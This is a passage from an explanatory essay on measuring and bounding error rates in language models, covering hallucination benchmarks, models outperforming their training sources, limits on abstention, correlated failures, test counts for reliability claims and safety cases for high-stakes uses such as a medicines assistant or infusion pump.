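4. After a fixed number of rounds, pick one of the earlier models at random. Release an output from it only if some later model could also produce it, and otherwise give an output known to be valid.

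Step 4 works because a later model probably can't produce many of the same errors as an earlier one. If it could, the oracle would probably have caught one of these errors, and the learner would then have excluded the later model.

The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of models in the family, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles the number of queries. It is also inversely proportional to the error rate the developer will tolerate, so reducing that rate from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many. The guarantee also assumes that the oracle is always right, so if the pharmacist believes a myth, the learner won't exclude it.

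### Selecting synthetic data and looking up answers

The filter can also select generated records before the next model trains on them. In the earlier toy calculation, each round of training adds errors to 2% of the outputs. If all the data come from the previous model, the error rate grows towards 100%. With a checker that catches 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct records, the error rate settles at about 2.2%. If the checker has a 50% chance of catching each error in every round, the rate settles at about 4.3%.

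The second figure assumes that the checker may still catch an error later if it misses it once. If the checker always misses the same half of the errors, one point of new errors per round passes every check, and these errors accumulate as if there were no checker. Developers should therefore change the checker's sources between rounds instead of repeating the same check.

Retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before answering, removes the assumption that the model's only information comes from its training records. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions, each with two follow-ups, about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in about 30% with it.

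Web search was better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false claims about real ones. On research questions, it reduced errors in the reference itself from 38.6% to 7%, and cases where the source didn't support the claim from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, missing facts are no longer the main problem, but the model can still misreport what it finds. Models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 may do better.

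### How a model can outperform its sources

The copying bound assumes that the generator stays close to its training distribution. Low-temperature sampling violates this assumption, and the model can then make fewer errors than the people who wrote its data.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for several sources with different areas of expertise. Suppose five writers each know a different fifth of the topics perfectly and guess evenly among 100 answers on the rest. On any topic, one writer knows the answer and the other four guess, so the correct answer appears in 20.8% of the records and each wrong answer in only 0.8%. A model that copies the data is right 20.8% of the time, as is each writer. Near temperature zero, the model gives the most common answer, which is always right if it has enough records.

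This depends on the guesses being scattered. If the four other writers share one misconception, the wrong answer appears in 80% of the records. A copying model is then wrong 80% of the time, and lowering the temperature makes it wrong every time.

In the chess experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a low temperature. A low temperature didn't help the model trained on players rated up to 1500. The training data included neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings.

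To find out where the improvement came from, the experimenters examined the first model's positions with Stockfish, a strong chess program. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonable moves until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually better than the blunders.

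The stronger players' games contained less varied moves, which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle game. They also caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

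#### When the sources share misconceptions

Abreu and colleagues describe another way to outperform the sources, which works even when non-experts share mistakes. It requires people to write mostly about what they know. Suppose one author is right about heart medicines 90% of the time and about antibiotics 50% of the time, and for a second author it is the other way round. If users ask about both equally often, each author is right 70% of the time. If each writes 90% of the records in their own field, a model that copies the data is right

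0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

of the time. This doesn't require a low temperature, and it is consistent with the copying bound, because the records themselves are 86% correct. The model outperforms both authors because they don't contribute equally to every topic.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts divided into 5,000 topics. Each simulated author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model achieved high accuracy when there were enough authors who kept closely to their own topics. This advantage weakened when the authors wrote more about topics they didn't know.

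They also consider questions that no single source can answer. One author may know which enzyme a medicine blocks, and another may know which medicines that enzyme breaks down. A generative model that learns both facts could predict an interaction between the medicines that neither author knows. The arbitrary-facts model excludes such inferences, so its bound doesn't apply to these questions.

#### Weaker teachers

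The same principle can apply when the teachers are models. In a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues, five artificial experts each used a different distorted version of the correct rule to sort examples into ten classes. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels did better than the best expert when the distortions differed enough and the temperature was low.

In a related effect, which Burns and colleagues (2023) call *weak-to-strong generalization*, large language models learn from smaller or less trained ones and surpass them. A strong model may already have learned things that its teacher hasn't, so it can sometimes correct the teacher's mistakes even when it has only one teacher. But if the teacher makes the same mistake consistently, the labels contain no evidence against it, and the strong model may learn it along with the task.

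### Are errors inevitable?

The dispute over this question is partly about what "inevitable" means. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. In November 2026, however, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quoted Vempala, a co-author, as saying that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are compatible if the second applies only to models that remain calibrated, as pretrained models tend to be. Further training can make a model abstain on questions where it would otherwise guess.

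A stronger objection is that a model that always abstains is useless, and useful abstention may be hard to achieve. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that for some families of questions, no computer program can avoid errors without leaving answerable questions unanswered. Here is a short version of the argument, which relies on classical theorems about what computers can decide.

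Suppose a system always replies within a finite time and never errs. Its questions have the form "Does this program print *yes* when it runs on its own code?" The programs that matter are those that eventually print either *yes* or *no*. On all others, the system may abstain. Now write a program that reads the code of any program, puts the question about that program to the system, and prints the opposite of the reply. If the system abstains, it prints *yes*. Run this program on its own code:

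1. If the system replies "yes", the program prints *no*, so the reply was an error.
2. If the system replies "no", the program prints *yes*, so the reply was again an error.
3. If the system abstains, the program prints *yes*, so the question had a definite answer that the system failed to give.

Since the system never errs, it must abstain, even though anyone could find the missing answer by running the program and waiting. Imamura notes that a procedure allowed to run forever can answer all such questions, but it never replies about programs that print nothing. The abstentions are therefore unavoidable only because the system must always stop and reply.

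This is a worst-case result, and Imamura says it doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate. It also doesn't apply to every formal subject. For example, a program can in principle correctly answer every question about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

The medicines assistant faces only finitely many questions, so this result doesn't limit it. Its harder problem is to recognize which questions it can answer correctly. In the arbitrary-facts model with clean data, a lookup table solves this by answering the questions it has a record for and abstaining on the others. A neural network has no such table, and Guo and Li's memory result shows that a judge with limited memory can't accept every fact and reject every falsehood. A model that compresses its facts must therefore risk some errors or withhold some facts in its training data.

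Kalai and colleagues argue that recognizing one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in that language, but a model with some knowledge of it has to judge its confidence each time. The example therefore supports their point when a model has no relevant knowledge, but also shows why partial knowledge makes abstention difficult. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that the four models in the SimpleQA experiment could not reliably judge when to abstain.

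Users may not reward a model that abstains. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to explicit admissions of ignorance. A developer whose assistant abstains at the right moments could still lose those users to a competitor whose assistant guesses.

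## Turn an error rate into a risk

An error rate includes both harmless and dangerous mistakes. To estimate harm, a developer also needs to know how often people use the assistant, how many of its errors are dangerous, and how many of those somebody catches in time.

### From errors to harm

Expected harm is a product of five factors:

number of uses × error rate × share of errors that are dangerous × share of dangerous errors that nobody catches × harm per event

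Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, 1% of its errors are dangerous, and patients and pharmacists miss 10% of the dangerous ones. A million uses then lead to:

- errors: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000
- dangerous errors: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- harmful events: 100 × 0.10 = 10

If each event costs three days in hospital on average, the expected harm is 30 days per million uses.

Each share applies only to the errors that remain after the previous step. A pharmacist who catches 90% of all errors may catch a much smaller share of the dangerous ones, because a doubled dose is harder to notice than one a hundred times too high. If pharmacists miss half of the dangerous errors, the number of harmful events rises from 10 to 50.

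Measuring the share of errors that are dangerous requires checking many answers. At an error rate of 1%, someone has to check about 100,000 answers to find 1,000 errors. If 10 of those errors are dangerous, the true share lies between about 0.5% and 1.8% with 95% confidence. This uncertainty alone widens the estimate of 10 harmful events to a range of 5 to 18.

### A lower bound on errors is not one on dangerous errors

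Dangerous outputs are a subset of all errors, so an upper bound on the error rate is also an upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors. A lower bound on the error rate, however, is not a lower bound on the rate of dangerous errors. Two assistants could both satisfy a lower bound of 2% with an error rate of exactly 2%, even if one is wrong only about the colour of tablets and the other only about doses.

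A developer who knows what share of a model's errors are dangerous can multiply that share by the bound on the error rate to get a bound on the rate of dangerous errors. If 1% of errors are dangerous, the bound of 16.5% from facts seen once or never implies a dangerous error rate of at least 0.165%, before subtracting the calibration gap. But the share is specific to one model and one mix of questions. For example, an assistant that abstains on all dose questions may have a share close to zero.

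Applying the bounds directly to dangerous errors rarely helps. The copying bound holds for any event, including "the output is dangerous". But if 0.02% of the records contain a dangerous falsehood, the bound drops to zero once the generator is more than 0.02 percentage points away from its data. The reduction from judging to producing does no better. If 10 of the 99 wrong answers to a question are dangerous, the other 89 have to count as valid, together with the correct answer and "I don't know". The correction |V|/|E| is then 91/10, or 910%.

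### Many uses

If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the results for an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Uses | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Engineers derive very strict targets from this arithmetic. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common target for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

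If errors are not independent, their expected number stays the same, but the chance of at least one error changes. Suppose 10,000 hospitals ask the assistant the same question on the same morning, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it always gets this question wrong. The chance of any error is only 0.01%, but if there is an error, all 10,000 hospitals get the wrong answer at once.

### Why copies fail together

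Copies of one model share their parameters and their training records. Near temperature zero, they make the same mistake on the same question, so a second copy adds no protection. At higher temperatures their answers vary, and a vote removes the mistakes that differ from copy to copy.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied the errors that remain after voting. For each school mathematics problem template, they generated about 100,000 variants by changing names and numbers, had small language models answer each variant several times, and took a vote among the answers. The remaining failures clustered on a few inputs. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. For example, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. More votes per problem strengthened the clustering, because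 voting removed the scattered errors but not the systematic ones.

Separately built systems also fail together more often than one would expect. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two or more fail in the same run is about 3 in a trillion. At one run per second, a system that takes a majority vote then fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. They calculate that without independence, this probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², a million times higher than in the independent case.

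Experiments contradict the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite a test by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The average failure rate was 0.07%, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. For example, suppose 1% of questions are hard, and each of two assistants gets 10% of the hard ones wrong and all the others right. Each then has an error rate of 0.1%. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on one in a million. But even if they err independently on each hard question, both are wrong on 1% × 10% × 10% of all questions, or one in 10,000.

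### Errors over many steps

An assistant that carries out a task in many steps can make an error at each one. If the error rate is 1% per step and any error spoils the result, a 100-step task fails 63% of the time. If a check after each step catches and repairs 90% of the errors, the failure rate falls to 9.5%.

Later steps can also repair earlier mistakes. If 1% of steps introduce an error into a correct draft, and each later step has a 20% chance of correcting it, the draft is wrong about 4.8% of the time in the long run:

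0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 0.048

This applies to a draft that the assistant can still revise, but not to a prescription it has already sent or to an error that the model repeats at every step.

### How many tests a claim needs

Testers can prove a low error rate without any theory of its causes. If the rate is p, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this is below 5%, a flawless run rules out p with 95% confidence. The number of tests needed is

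n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this is 29,956 tests, or about 30,000, all without an error.

A single failure lowers the pass rate that testers can claim. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives figures for a task in which a system passes only if it correctly reads all of about 43,700 events in a long text. If the system passes on all 299 test texts, testers can claim a pass rate of at least 99%. If it fails on one of them, they can claim only 98.4%. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 texts to support the 99% claim. For the 1 in 10,000 target, allowing one error raises the number of tests from 30,000 to about 47,400.

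The extra tests can be worth running, because a good assistant may fail the stricter plan by bad luck. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has only a 74% chance of completing 30,000 tests without an error. It has a 92% chance of passing the plan that tolerates one error.

A system with a perfect test record can still have a failure rate above zero. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated descriptions into SysML v2, a language for engineering designs. Only 51% of 604 first attempts conformed to the language's rules, but all 604 did after the models revised them using feedback from a checker. The true failure rate after revision could still be as high as 0.5%, and this limit applies only to the mix of tasks and models in the test.

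Testers who care only about dangerous errors can ignore the others. If 30,000 answers contain 300 harmless errors and no dangerous one, the rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. To show that harmful events stay below 10 per million uses, the testers need about 300,000 trials that include the pharmacists' checks.

These figures all assume that the judge of the answers makes no mistakes. If the judge misses half the errors, 30,000 answers with no detected errors show only that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000.

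### Targets in aviation and industry

IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the highest level allows dangerous failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The table compares this limit with other targets, including two for nuclear reactors that Littlewood and Strigini cite in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper.

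| Target | Highest failure rate | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 3, on demand | 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| IEC 61508, level 4, on demand | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B reactor | 10⁻⁷ per demand | 30 million demands |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor | 10⁻⁹ per demand | 3 billion demands |
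| IEC 61508, level 4, continuous operation | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic failures in civil aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 340,000 years |

Thirty thousand tests would thus be enough for the least demanding kind of system at the highest level. For the other systems at the top of the scale, the standard doesn't rely on testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at level 4, while another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The aviation target formally excludes software faults.

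### Why testing alone falls short

Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take over a million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

They allow an exception for a system that receives one input a month and needs only a tenth of a second to process each, which could meet the same target with 16 days of testing. An assistant that answers questions resembles this exception more than an aircraft's controls do. At 1,000 answers per second, it would produce 3 billion test answers in 35 days. But if a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take 100 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini likewise observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made long simulated tests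 feasible, shifting the doubt to whether the test equipment and the judge of the results can be trusted.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for the ten-hour mission, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which is a particular concern for language models because further training can change unrelated answers.

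Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how much a flawless record is worth to someone with no prior belief about the failure rate. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

So after 30,000 flawless answers, there is only an even chance that the next 30,000 will be flawless too. The chance that the next million will all be flawless is 30,000/1,030,000, or about 3%.

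Other evidence can strengthen the claim, but only moderately. If a development method has produced ten systems that met their targets, and we know nothing else about it, the estimated chance that the eleventh will meet its target is 11/12. A mathematical proof that software matches its specification can contain mistakes, and the specification may not match the world. Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence available for it. They reject some later readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper, that nobody can ever demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

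### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail test discards information. A model that gives a harmless answer may have been close to giving a dangerous one, and its probabilities can reveal this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the probability that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. Their method works as follows:

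1. Draw a sample of queries and measure the elicitation probability of each, from the model's own probabilities or by repeated sampling.
2. Keep the ten highest values.
3. Fit a line to them on a transformed scale, −ln(−ln p), against the logarithm of how rare such a value is among the queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

On this scale, a straight line means that the size of the probability's exponent (the 9 in 10⁻⁹) shrinks by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in queries. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks by a third each time. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴ for the worst query in 10,000 and about 0.2% for the worst in 100,000.

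Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can guide further testing but can't replace a confidence limit. The researchers tested over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that queries in use come from the same source as the sample.

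Later methods concentrate tests where failures are likely, then reweight the results to match the real mix of questions. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm that learns which numbers in a problem lead to failure, and needed up to 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. They found failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time. The method requires problems with known answers and at least some observed failures. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures.

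Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If 10% of prompts produce an answer longer than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those produce one longer than 2,000, and 10% of those produce one longer than 4,000, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an answer longer than 4,000 tokens. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often 12 models produce excessively long answers. However, they generated the prompts with another model, and they warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in actual use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high wastes effort on false alarms.

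Proof can reduce the number of tests too. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a simple safety monitor proven correct for 99.43% of its inputs. Testers need to sample only from the remaining 0.57%, where each test is 176 times as informative. Similarly, if the medicines assistant answers 99% of requests from a database that reproduces approved product information without error, its overall error rate is below 1 in 10,000 as long as the rate on the other 1% is below 1 in 100. Showing this takes about 300 flawless tests on that 1%, instead of 30,000 on all requests. The developer must also show that the software always sends each request to the right entry.

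### Clinical notes and generated code

Measured error rates rarely cover the whole chain. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, come closer than most because they also graded how serious the errors were. Language models wrote 450 notes from transcripts of medical consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, and doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript didn't support, and the doctors rated 84 of these as major errors, which could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 contained information that the notes should have included but didn't, and 286 of these omissions were major.

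The rate of major invented statements is 0.65% per sentence. A note has about 29 sentences, so there are about 0.19 such statements per note. If they are spread at random, about one note in six contains at least one. Major omissions were more frequent, at 0.64 per note. The study doesn't show how many of these errors a busy doctor would miss before signing the note, or how many patients would be harmed.

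It also doesn't show that false or missing training data caused the errors. The correct information was in the transcript, so the argument about facts seen once or never doesn't apply. Better prompts and workflows reduced the major errors, which suggests that much of the problem was how the models used the text they were given.

Veracode, which sells security-testing tools, gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each task had a missing piece of code that a programmer could write either securely or with a well-known type of flaw. An automatic analyser found that the models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases. The rate was 72% for tasks in Java and 86% for tasks where the possible flaw was cross-site scripting, which lets attackers run their own code in a visitor's browser. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often than others,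 but their code was no more secure.

The 45% applies to tasks that Veracode chose because they are prone to security flaws, not to all generated programs. An automatic analyser can also raise false alarms or miss flaws. To estimate the harm, one would need to know how many flaws survive code review, how many an attacker can reach, and what the attacker could do with them. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

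Insecure examples in public code are a plausible cause of the flaws in generated code, since a model that copies its data would copy them too. Veracode's test can't confirm this, because it didn't vary the training data. The models may also have been able to write secure code but didn't because nobody asked for it. The medical poisoning experiments are better evidence about causes, because the researchers changed the data and compared the resulting models. A similar test for code would train one model on a set of programs and another on the same set with the known flaws removed.

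### When one error is too many

For many uses, the average error rate is what matters. A shop that uses a model to write product descriptions can add up the cost of corrections and complaints, and halving the error rate roughly halves that cost. The shop may find a lower bound of 1% acceptable, and a few hundred tests are enough to plan its budget.

An assistant that controls an infusion pump is different, because no number of correct doses makes up for a fatal one. To keep the chance of any fatal error in a million uses below 1%, the fatal error rate must be below about 1 in 100 million uses. Showing this by testing would take 300 million flawless trials. The developer needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use. Test results alone can't support this argument, so it needs other kinds of evidence too.

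The most valuable addition is a barrier that doesn't depend on the model's answer being right, such as a pump that physically can't deliver more than a set maximum dose. If the assistant orders a dangerous dose once in 10,000 uses and the barrier fails to stop one dangerous order in 10,000, a dangerous dose gets through once in 100 million uses. The developer can demonstrate each rate with about 30,000 tests, but the barrier's failure rate must be measured on the kind of dangerous orders the assistant really produces. Testing the barrier on invented orders would assume that the barrier and the assistant fail independently, an assumption that proved false in the experiment with 27 programs.

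At one dangerous order per 10,000 uses, collecting 30,000 real dangerous orders would take 300 million uses. Methods that generate realistic examples of rare failures could reduce that number. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, no earlier training method did better than a simple baseline that collects examples of the behaviour by brute force and trains the model on them, which suggests that the methods are still immature. Engineers can avoid much of this testing by using a barrier whose behaviour they can prove, such as a mechanical limit.

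Proofs about the learned component itself are still far from these targets. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) reports bounds of 9% and 18% on the probability that a simulated walking robot violates its safety rules. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines proof with sampling for vehicles that steer by camera. Its guarantee holds only if a second neural network, which generates the camera images for the proof, can reproduce every real view to within a stated tolerance.

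A safety case must also allow for the chance that its own argument is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that even expensive analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable are often mistaken. If an argument supports a failure rate of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a mistake and that the true rate is one in 10,000, that chance raises the expected rate to about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed rate.

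If the evidence falls short, the developer can limit exposure. Littlewood and Strigini suggest accepting a less strict requirement early in a system's life, provided that society openly decides to bear the risk and nobody presents that decision as a technical finding. The pump could start in a few wards, with a nurse confirming every dose, and expand only as its failure-free record grows. If the number of uses doubles at each stage, then by their formula someone with no other evidence can expect only even odds that the next stage will be free of failures, so the nurse or the mechanical limit has to stay in place while the record builds.
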